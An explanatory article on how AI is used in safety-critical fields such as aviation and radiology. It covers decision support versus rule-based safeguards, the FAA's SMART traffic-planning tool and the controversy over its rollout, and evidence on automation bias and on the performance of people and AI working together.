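# AI in safety-critical work: supporting decisions, and limiting learned models with rule-based safeguards

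## What separates analysing data from making a decision?

Safety-critical work is work in which a failure can kill or injure people or cause major damage. Examples include flying an airliner, setting an insulin dose, driving in traffic and running a chemical plant. Computers have been used in such work for decades, mostly to follow instructions that engineers wrote out in full. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds software whose detailed behaviour nobody wrote out, and engineers and regulators limit it in two main ways. A person can make the decision and use the AI only to analyse data or give advice, or the AI can act by itself within limits that simpler rules enforce.

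Using AI to support decisions and limiting learned models with rule-based safeguards both depend on telling analysis apart from decision. Drawing a graph is clearly analysis and closing a fuel valve is clearly a decision, but most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

### Learned models and explicit rules

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. To train a neural network, developers give it many past cases, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. The trained network then computes outputs for new cases. An explicit rule is a statement that one engineer writes and another can read and check, such as "if the turbine temperature passes this value, shut the engine down".

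A rule covers only what its author foresaw. In the 1980s developers tried to put operators' expertise into rule-based "expert systems". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, recounts that these never became useful in operations, partly because experienced operators know far more than their written procedures contain. Davidson and Stephens, in *Advanced Health Management System for the Space Shuttle Main Engine*, describe a narrower weakness in an engine controller that compared single pressures and temperatures with fixed limits. It could not diagnose the many faults that disturb a wide range of readings without pushing any one of them over its limit.

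Learned models are good at finding patterns across many variables, provided the data exist. The EUROCONTROL paper gives the example of a model trained on hundreds of thousands of approaches to one runway. But airlines and manufacturers keep much of their data private for commercial reasons, and synthetic data can distort real operating experience. The calculations inside a trained model are also hard to follow, so an engineer cannot predict from them what it will do with an unfamiliar input. Every such system has an operational domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it and showed it to work. Outside those conditions, it may stop responding or produce an invented answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

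### The four-stage model

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) set out the standard way to describe how much of a task a machine has taken over. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage depends on the one before it. A machine can do all, some or none of the work at each stage, so the level of automation has to be described separately for each. For example, a system might collect data fully automatically, do part of the analysis and leave the rest to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, which matters a good deal for whoever has to catch the machine's mistakes.

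Engine vibration illustrates all four stages. A failing bearing or a broken blade changes how an engine shakes, and sensors can detect the change before the part gives way.

| Stage | What the machine produces | Who can still stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensor readings | Designers, by comparing several sensors; later, anyone with independent data |
| Analysing it | A trend plot, then an alert when the trend crosses a threshold | The engineer or pilot who reads the plot or alert |
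| Selecting a decision | A recommended inspection | The engineer who accepts or rejects the advice |
| Carrying it out | An automatic shutdown | Designers beforehand, or someone with an override and time to use it |

#### From sensor to alert

A faulty sensor corrupts every later step, so designers try to catch the fault at the sensor. The vibration protection that Boeing and NASA developed for the Shuttle's main engines used three sensors for each high-pressure pump. Software first disqualified any sensor whose signal looked implausible. The system could order a shutdown only if at least two sensors remained and all of them agreed. If fewer than two remained, the protection switched itself off.

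A trend plot leaves all the judgement to its reader, while an alert removes some of it because somebody has already chosen what level counts as abnormal. Vibrationdata, a technical blog, gives the example of a machine that normally vibrates at 1.8 millimetres per second. The alarm is set near 2.9, close to the machine's baseline, to give staff time to plan. The automatic trip, which stops the machine, is set between 7.1 and 8.9, where continuing to run risks destroying it.

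An alert also helps only if someone notices it. In December 2016 the monitoring system on a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter worked as it should, recording a series of vibration readings over the limit from a bearing in the tail rotor controls. According to *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), a maintenance engineer downloaded the data overnight and spotted a related anomaly, but missed the readings over the limit, partly because of how the analysis tool displayed them. The helicopter went back into service. Its system recorded more such readings on the next day's first flight, but nobody was due to examine them until it returned to Aberdeen. The helicopter then lost yaw control while landing on a North Sea platform and spun through about 180 degrees on the deck, though nobody was hurt.

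Time can also be short. The AAIB's early findings on another helicopter, in *EC225 LP Super Puma G-CHCN* (2012), show that a gear vibration indicator passed its amber and then its red threshold within a single flight, on the day the aircraft later ditched, so checking it every evening would have been too slow.

In the 1989 accident at Kegworth in England, the aircraft's automation displayed engine vibration on a small dial, and two busy pilots had to notice and interpret it with no warning light or sound. According to *Boeing 737-400*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a fan blade broke in the left engine of the British Midland airliner. The vibration gauge for that engine went to its maximum of five units, while the right engine's stayed below one. The crew throttled back the right engine, and when the shaking stopped at about the same moment, they took this as proof that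 they had found the fault. They shut down the healthy engine. The damaged one failed on the approach, and 47 people died.

#### From recommendation to shutdown

When the machine recommends an inspection, it moves into the third stage. The engineer then decides whether to follow the recommendation instead of working out what the vibration means. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automating the first two stages can improve on unaided human performance even when the automation is right only about 70% of the time. Automated decisions depend more on people trusting the machine to the right degree, because the person is judging a finished proposal, so an error rate that is tolerable in a plot can be harmful in a recommendation.

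An automatic shutdown leaves no time for a person to review the data. NASA's *Space Shuttle Main Engine Advanced Health Management System* (2007) describes processors that checked pump vibration 20 times a second and a controller that would stop the engine at once if the vibration passed safe limits. The risk was that bad data would stop a healthy engine. NASA had kept an earlier vibration cutoff inactive in flight after data from one mission showed that sensor noise would have caused a false shutdown.

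During a Shuttle launch in July 1985, two temperature sensors on one engine's fuel pump failed. The controller rejected the first because its reading was impossible. The second drifted past the limit but stayed within the plausible range, so the controller shut the engine down. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) reports that other measurements suggested the pump was fine. Then a sensor on another engine failed, and the remaining sensor there seemed to be failing too. Jenny Howard, the flight controller watching the engines, called for the crew to disable the automatic limits, and the Shuttle reached orbit on two engines. A senior NASA official cautioned that nobody could be sure the last sensor would have stopped the second engine, so it might be wrong to say that Howard saved the Shuttle. Her call does show that stopping an error this late can require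 a person to act within seconds on something the controller's limits do not take into account, in this case that the Shuttle could not safely lose another engine.

NASA introduced the newer vibration system in stages. It flew in monitor-only mode on one engine in December 2006, gained the authority to shut down one engine in June 2007, and was due to have that authority over all three in August. The system ran the same kind of calculation on the same sensors in both modes, but in monitor-only mode it only analysed the data, while in active mode NASA also let it decide whether to shut down an engine and carry out that decision.

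### Why the boundary moves

Authority can also shift to software without anyone granting it, commonly through ranking. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes simulated target-engagement tasks with different levels of decision automation. At the low level, the operator received every possible engagement in order of priority, and at the medium level, only the top three. The operator chooses in both cases, but at the medium level the software has already rejected everything below third place, and the operator can't disagree with rejections that aren't shown. Operators also rated their workload higher when the automation only supplied information, and they trusted automation more when it recommended decisions. Both findings give a busy workplace a reason to prefer automation that recommends decisions.

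Equipment that nobody would call a decision-maker also filters data this way. The Kegworth aircraft had two vibration sensors on each engine, but the cockpit gauge used only the forward one and showed any value above five as five. Designers had decided years before the flight what the pilots could know about vibration.

Habit is another route. Suppose that a system's advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The person catches a share *c* of the wrong advice and puts it right, but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the good advice. The share of wrong final decisions is then

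*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the person accepts everything, *c* and *f* are both zero and the result is *e*, the same as if the software had acted alone. Disagreeing with some of the advice is not enough to help. If the advice is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors but overrules 1% of the good advice ends up with 1.98% wrong decisions, hardly better than no reviewer. The benefit depends on whether people overrule the advice in the right cases. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes this harder.

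*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, proposes that AI should present options and never a fixed outcome, so that the decision stays with the crew. The AI should show how it selected the options and how confident it is, and the pilot should choose one, or none, and start any action. This would stop the AI from giving the crew a single answer to accept or reject, but it is less effective against filtering, because the AI still selects which options to list. The European research project HAIKU, for example, is studying a cockpit assistant that helps a crew divert to another airport, weighing fuel, runway length, distance and passengers' onward connections. If such an assistant dropped an airport because of poor connections, the crew might never consider it, even if the screen showed three good options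 with a clear explanation of each.

When information arrives also affects how much of the decision is left to the crew. After the S-92A accident, the AAIB recommended near real-time analysis of helicopter vibration data, with any reading over the limit available to the crew at least before take-off and after landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) declined to require this. It argued that it is very hard to show that a system is reliable enough for in-flight warnings that demand drastic action, such as landing immediately, when the action itself can be dangerous. The AAIB replied that this was why it had focused on warnings on the ground, and rated the response "Not Adequate". A warning on the ground gives the crew a reason to call an engineer, whereas a warning to land at once during a flight over the sea is close to an order. EASA's objection is strong for in-flight warnings,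 but for warnings on the ground its published response offered little beyond a judgement that a requirement was unjustified and might be counterproductive.

### Two arrangements, and two meanings of "hybrid"

Decision support is output that informs or advises a person who then decides. Trend plots, alerts and recommended inspections qualify if the person can, and sometimes does, decide against what the output suggests.

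In the other arrangement, the machine acts and a rule-based safeguard constrains it. A rule-based safeguard is a check or limit that engineers write explicitly to restrict what another system can do, such as the vibration limit on the Shuttle's engines. A hybrid architecture joins a learned model to rule-based components and defines how authority is divided between them. For example, a learned model might adjust an engine's fuel flow for efficiency, while a fixed rule caps the temperature and overrides the model at the cap. Many such designs rely on runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and intervening before it leaves its safe limits.

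"Hybrid AI" often means a model that combines learning with symbolic reasoning, which draws inferences from explicitly stated facts and rules. Regulators are starting to cover these techniques. EASA added symbolic AI to the proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which also extends beyond the levels of AI that assist or cooperate with people. A trade summary, Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, lists hybrid systems with knowledge-based and generative ones as a later extension of the agency's rules. Hybrid models combine learning and symbolic reasoning inside the part that produces the answer, which does not give a separate component the power to block that answer. They may therefore need a rule-based safeguard as much as any neural network does.

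Designers can combine decision support with automatic limits in one system. A learned model could rank a fleet's engines by how urgently they need inspection and leave the schedule to a maintenance engineer, while a fixed rule grounds any aircraft whose vibration passes the red threshold, regardless of its ranking. The Shuttle programme planned a similar division, though its algorithms were drawn from engineers' own methods instead of training. As Davidson and Stephens describe it, a separate computer would diagnose faults across many sensors and recommend milder responses than shutdown, such as throttling down. Two independent channels would compare results before any recommendation reached the engine controller. The plan also kept a way to inhibit the recommendations, consistent with the existing practice of disabling the automatic limits once an engine was lost and the crew needed the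 others.

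## How is AI used for analysis in air traffic and flight safety today?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying in the United States and runs its air traffic control. Since September 2026, FAA traffic planners have used an AI system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) to forecast congestion and suggest which flights to move. In terms of the four-stage model, SMART gathers information, analyses it and helps select a decision. The FAA and airlines also use AI to search records of past flights for hazards and for parts that are wearing out.

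### What SMART does

SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* adds airline schedules, airport capacity and operational constraints. Until now these data sat in separate systems, and controllers often had to work from numerous screens and spreadsheets, according to the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Some of the benefit may therefore come from putting the data on one map, which doesn't require AI.

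SMART uses these inputs to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. Each runway and each sector (the block of airspace that one controller or a small team manages) can handle a limited number of aircraft at a time, and storms or staff shortages lower that limit. If thunderstorms close two routes out of Washington, for instance, the flights planned for both will crowd onto a third. A forecast made before departure gives planners time to hold some flights at the gate or reroute them. Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead and planned to start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Predictions made months ahead are mostly useful for finding schedule problems, such as too many departures in the same hour, because nobody can forecast a particular storm that early.

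The FAA also says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", which could mean scheduling conflicts or, as is usual in air traffic control, two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford spoke in June of the thousands of scheduling conflicts that staff manage every day and that end up as delays. The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) gave an example of the second kind, in which the software predicts that two flights might converge and suggests a change of route. The first meaning fits better with the FAA's fact sheet, which calls SMART a "planning layer" and describes most of its work as happening before flights depart.

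The recommendations concern routes, departure times and the order of arrivals. Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, reported that the FAA would begin by rescheduling flights that airlines had cancelled because of bad weather, and would later coordinate schedules and routes before departure.

### Who accepts a recommendation

Specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the system's output and send recommendations to the FAA's Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationally. The command centre passes each recommendation to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, and managers there decide whether to use it, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Ryan and Pope, 2026).

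BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which local controllers make that final choice. The difference matters because a controller who can refuse a reroute is a further check on it, but if a manager has already accepted the reroute, the controller receives it as part of the day's plan. In October members of Congress asked the FAA whether controllers could override a recommendation after their facility's leadership had accepted it, and whether anyone would record the override.

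Three reviews give people chances to stop a bad reroute. They offer much less protection against a problem that SMART fails to predict, because the specialists start from its output and the local managers see only what the specialists and the command centre pass on. If SMART does not predict that a sector will overload, there is no recommendation to review. Somebody would have to notice the problem through the FAA's older traffic management systems, which SMART works alongside, and this protection will last only as long as staff keep using those systems to look for problems themselves.

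### Why separating aircraft stays with controllers

Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, usually five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in US en route airspace. They have little time to do it. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close the gap at 16 nautical miles a minute, so aircraft 80 nautical miles apart would meet in five minutes. A planner considering a reroute before departure has more time and can ask a colleague, check the weather again or drop the idea.

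Errors in rerouting are also less dangerous than errors in separating aircraft. A poor reroute wastes fuel or makes a sector busier, but a controller can still prevent a collision. If the same software also separated the aircraft, one wrong forecast could both create a problem and keep the software from detecting it. According to the FAA's fact sheet, controllers remain responsible for separation, and the US transportation department told Reuters that SMART does not actively manage planes in the sky.

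Planning can still affect safety through workload. If the staffing data show four controllers on duty at a facility but one has just gone home sick, SMART might recommend sending extra flights through airspace that is already short of controllers. Each reroute would look reasonable on its own, but the remaining controllers would have more aircraft to keep apart and less attention for each. Local managers are well placed to catch this error because they know who is at work, but they are less able to catch an error in a forecast of traffic arriving from three centres away.

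### From contract to nationwide use

The FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, on 22 June 2026. The company beat two much larger competitors, Palantir and Thales. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years and covers Flow Management Data and Services, the new data backbone of the command centre, and SMART, an enhancement within it.

SMART began operating on 21 September for flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause it. They understood that a 90-day evaluation was under way and that the FAA would expand SMART only afterwards. But the FAA extended it to centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November, 50 days after the launch, to the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

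Three days later, a communications failure stopped departures across the country for several hours. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that an update to the network linking the air traffic control system had led to a reboot and a crash. The timing drew attention to SMART, but Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026) reports that the FAA ruled it out as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If that is right, SMART's design has one of the main advantages of decision support, since a failure in the advisory software should not spread to the equipment that controllers depend on.

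### What the first figures measure

In its 10 November statement, the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons in total. That is fewer than four reroutes a day, while the FAA handles more than 45,000 flights daily. A small number is to be expected from a limited launch, but it provides little evidence of how SMART will perform nationwide.

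The FAA did not give a comparison group. The time saved by a reroute must be an estimate, because no one observed how long the flight would have taken on its original route. If the estimate assumed a long delay that would in fact have cleared, it overstates the time saved. Dispatchers and FAA staff also rerouted flights around congestion long before SMART, so they might have found some of the 180 routes without it.

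An average over rerouted flights also leaves out other flights, which can be delayed when a rerouted flight moves into airspace they were due to use. A fair count would include all the flights in the region, along with the recommendations that managers rejected and their reasons. The savings may still be real. According to Popular Science's *The FAA just made East Coast flight routes shorter*, Alaska Airlines had earlier reported an average saving of 5.3 minutes from Air Space Intelligence's routes. But an airline choosing routes for its own flights does not have to divide airspace among competitors, as the FAA does.

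For seven weeks, only some FAA centres used SMART. The FAA could have tested it more rigorously by comparing delays at centres with and without it on days with similar weather, but gave up that comparison when it extended SMART to all 22 centres. It could still choose days at random on which some facilities work without the recommendations, and measure how total delay differs.

Minutes and gallons measure efficiency and would not reveal a safety problem. To detect one, the FAA would need to track how often aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, how often sectors exceed their limits, and how controllers rate their workload. Serious events are so rare that 50 days without one would be weak evidence that a change was safe. If the change doubled the rate of some dangerous event from one a year to two, the chance of seeing none in 50 days would fall only from about 87% to 76%.

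### The dispute over testing and oversight

The lawmakers' October letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) was mostly about missing evidence. The signatories had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They wrote that, according to several sources, frontline safety staff had heard about the launch only days before it or not at all. They also argued that overworked people are especially prone to automation bias and that US air traffic control is short of staff.

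Their questions are a reasonable list of what assurance (the evidence that a system is safe enough for its use) would have to cover here. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk document, and whether it had skipped or shortened any review to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage, which AI models it uses, and what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation. They cited a White House budget office memorandum that classifies AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", a label that requires testing before use, an independent review and operator training. Whether the label applies to SMART depends partly on whether a planning tool is part of a traffic control system.

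Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied on television that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace. Bedford has argued that better tools will lead to better decisions. Both replies address the fear that software will direct aircraft, and the FAA's description of SMART supports them on that point. Neither answers the questions about training, testing or what happens when the advice is wrong. Private explanations seem to have helped somewhat. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that Representative Don Beyer felt less worried after talking to Bedford, though Beyer still signed the letter a week later.

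When Air Space Intelligence won the contract, its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said the FAA was adopting "commercially proven technology" that already helped major airlines and would contribute to a safer airspace. The airline record is relevant to whether the forecasts work, but less relevant to safety, because airline dispatchers work with different controls and pressures from those in a busy en route centre.

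The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said the FAA had not consulted it on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance. Controllers know which reroutes look efficient on a map but cause trouble in the sector, and the FAA could have learned some of this from them before launch.

Airlines were divided over SMART, or at least cautious about its timing. The chief executives of Delta and American backed it, and the head of the industry's trade group praised it in June. But airlines warned that an abrupt transition could cause unnecessary cancellations, and the lawmakers quoted industry officials who thought SMART was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". An airline may welcome better forecasts but refuse to rebuild its schedule around them until they have worked through a week of bad weather.

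The FAA's announcement of the national extension did not address the lawmakers' questions. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, asking for the validation data and the safeguards that would keep traffic moving if SMART failed. They also raised reports of retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace, and asked for an answer by 30 November. Their strongest argument concerns the 90-day evaluation period. The FAA extended SMART before it ended, and had little reason to do so unless it already had good results, which it could have published.

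### Finding conflict areas after the Reagan National collision

SMART is used to look hours or months ahead. Other systems search records of completed flights, so analysts have time to check the results, but a hazard in those records can also go unnoticed for years.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aeroplanes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data before the accident, and could have found these encounters just by counting how often aircraft came within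 fixed horizontal and vertical distances of each other.

The FAA said afterwards that it was using machine learning to look for similar risks at other airports with both helicopter and aeroplane traffic, and language models to scan incident reports. It looked closely at Las Vegas, where sightseeing helicopters fly near airliners' paths, and changed how controllers handle helicopters there.

Software uses recorded flight tracks to calculate how close aircraft flying at the same time came to each other, and marks the places where close encounters cluster. It must then adjust for traffic volume, or the busiest airports will always look the most dangerous. Learned models help with tasks that simple thresholds handle badly, such as distinguishing a planned, visually controlled crossing from a near miss, or recognising that encounters at different airports share a cause. Specialists then review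 the clusters and decide whether to move a route or change a procedure.

A model can miss a cluster of encounters because its data are incomplete. The Army helicopter at Reagan National was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B, a system aircraft use to regularly transmit their location, although radar could still track it. A risk map based only on those broadcasts would have left out such flights and made their airspace look emptier and safer. Past tracks also contain no encounters on a route that opened last month. These gaps become harmful when officials treat an unmarked area as cleared and send their few reviewers elsewhere. If officials use the model to add places to the review list, a hazard it misses leaves people no worse off than before, but using it to take places off the list can remove the only review that would have found the hazard.

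### Sorting safety reports

Pilots, controllers and mechanics also describe hazards in writing. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from all of them and receives roughly 100,000 a year. A report might describe a confusing chart or a runway sign that crews keep misreading, neither of which shows up clearly in flight data.

Language models can sort these reports by topic, group those that describe similar events and put urgent ones first. A common method converts each report into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It can then group "we lined up with the taxiway" with "mistook the parallel taxiway for the runway", which a keyword search might not match.

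Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the sorting is safe. If 50 of 100,000 reports concerned one new hazard, a model that labelled every report as routine would be 99.95% accurate but miss all 50. A better model might find 40 of them and wrongly flag 2% of the routine reports. Analysts would then have about 2,000 reports to read instead of 100,000, including 40 examples of the hazard, which is enough to reveal a pattern.

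Whether that result is reassuring depends on which ten reports the model missed. If they resemble the other 40, analysts lose little. But if all ten came from crews of a newly introduced aircraft who used unfamiliar names for its systems, analysts would not see the hazard on that aircraft at all, and the model's score would still be 80%. A single report can also matter, for instance when a mechanic describes a wrongly assembled part that other aircraft may have too. Analysts can learn what the model tends to miss by reading a random sample of the reports it marked routine, though a small sample will rarely include the one urgent report.

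### Predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to estimate when a part will need attention, so that an airline can replace it at a convenient time before it fails. One approach trains a model on data from healthy engines to predict exhaust temperature from altitude, thrust and air temperature. After each flight, software subtracts the predicted temperature from the measured one. If the difference grows over several weeks, the software alerts an engineer. Another approach directly estimates how many flights a part has left.

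The second approach needs examples of parts that ran until they failed, which are rare in aviation because airlines replace parts early on purpose. NASA released simulated engine data to help fill this gap, and many researchers train and test their models on it. If an airline's mechanics always replaced a pump at 5,000 hours, a model trained on the airline's records may learn to predict the replacement date without learning anything about wear.

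Models are most likely to miss faults that past data doesn't help predict, such as a manufacturing defect in a new batch of parts or a crack that doesn't affect any sensor reading. Whether a missed fault causes harm depends on how the airline used the prediction. If the airline kept its fixed inspections and used the model only to schedule extra ones, a mechanic may still find the crack at the next inspection. But the crack has longer to grow if the airline inspected less often because the model predicted the engine was healthy. False alerts carry a smaller risk, because a mechanic may refit a part incorrectly after removing it unnecessarily.

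## Does a human with the final say make better decisions?

Managers review SMART's reroutes, and mechanics inspect engines that a model rates as healthy, to catch the software's mistakes. The case for decision support rests on these people catching most of the mistakes. Whether they do depends on how often they err in the same cases as the software and how often they simply accept its answer.

### The arithmetic of a second check

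Suppose an AI misses 2% of dangerous cases, such as cancers on a scan, and a person working alone misses 10%. If either can flag a case, the pair misses only the cases that both miss. If their errors are independent, that is 2% × 10% = 0.2% of dangerous cases, a tenth of the AI's own rate.

Now suppose that in 80% of the AI's misses, the person sees that the AI found nothing and doesn't check the case. Those cases make up 1.6% of all dangerous cases. In the other 20% of the AI's misses, the person checks properly but overlooks one in ten, which adds 0.04%. Together, the person and the AI miss 1.64% of dangerous cases, about eight times as many as if their errors were independent.

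Write *a* for the AI's miss rate, *h* for the person's, and *d* for the share of the AI's misses that the person accepts without really checking. The pair's miss rate is

*a*(*d* + (1 − *d*)*h*)

When *d* is 80%, even a perfect reviewer (*h* = 0) leaves 1.6% of dangerous cases undetected. Hiring better reviewers would barely help unless they also deferred less.

Errors by the person and the software may not be independent even if the person never defers to the software, because a small tumour hidden by dense tissue is hard for both to detect. The person can also make the outcome worse by dismissing correct alarms. The table applies the same miss rates to 10,000 dangerous cases.

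| Situation | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 |
| AI alone | 200 |
| Both check, and their errors are independent | 20 |
| Both check, but the person would miss half of what the AI misses | 100 |
| The person accepts 80% of the AI's misses | 164 |
| The person accepts 80% of the AI's misses and dismisses 1% of its correct alarms | 262 |

In the last row, the human and AI together do worse than the AI alone. Letting either raise the alarm also adds their false alarms together, so a fair test has to count both false alarms and misses.

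### What experiments on human-AI pairs found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare results across different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

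Pairs of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). AI usually helped the person, but using only the better of the two would usually have worked better still.

The average combines two opposite effects. Where people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One group of researchers found both effects using the same experimental design on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it in the wrong cases.

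This is awkward for decision support, since organizations often buy an AI system because it does part of the job better than their staff. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2023, so a person's involvement probably now lowers the score on more tasks.

Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to how well the pairs did. This is a reason to rely on them less heavily than the pilots' associations do in their proposal for cockpit AI. But the result is an average over many kinds of explanation, so a good one could still help.

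The meta-analysis is a limited guide to safety-critical work. Many of the participants were students or online workers, and the results varied enormously between experiments. An average of accuracy and quality scores is also a poor measure of rare, catastrophic errors. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to the person in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, but with so few results the gain could be due to chance.

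Medical studies since then have had similarly uneven results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed trials of doctors using AI and found clear gains in detection tasks, such as finding a polyp on a video image. The one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis gave some doctors access to the language model GPT-4. They scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and written cases leave out most of what a doctor learns by examining a patient. Still, GPT-4 alone did much better on these cases than the doctors who could use it, so the problem here was probably that the doctors relied on it too little.

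### How wrong advice affects expert readers

Researchers study automation bias in radiology with old scans because it would be unethical to deliberately give a radiologist wrong advice about a real patient. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

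Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

The experiment may overstate the danger in everyday work. Ten correct suggestions in a row encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, no patient's health depended on their answers, and choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the results also don't show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 images unaided. But the experiment may also understate the danger, because advice that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases should make an attentive radiologist suspicious, while users of a product that errs once in a hundred cases have far less reason to doubt it.

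An eye-tracking study published in July 2026 gives some idea of how the bias works. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. Their eyes also paused on fewer places and for less time, which suggests that many readers cut their search short rather than seeing the cancer and dismissing it.

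False alarms seem easier for experts to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. An expert can examine the marked spot and dismiss it, but misses, which matter most when a person is supposed to be the safeguard, leave no mark to show where to look again.

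Warning people about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous advice still misled doctors who had been taught how AI systems work and fail. In January 2024, five radiology societies noted in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies had cast doubt on whether a reader and an AI will catch each other's errors. The societies also described the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is right. A remedy for one tendency can worsen the other. For example, a radiologist who has learned to distrust the software may start dismissing its correct alarms.

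### Why the Swedish screening trial succeeded

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), one radiologist then read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists made every diagnosis, though Lund University, whose researchers took part in the trial, says the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

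Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not by itself show that a procedure is better. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds in women whose scans had seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results after two years of follow-up.

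| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported procedure also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

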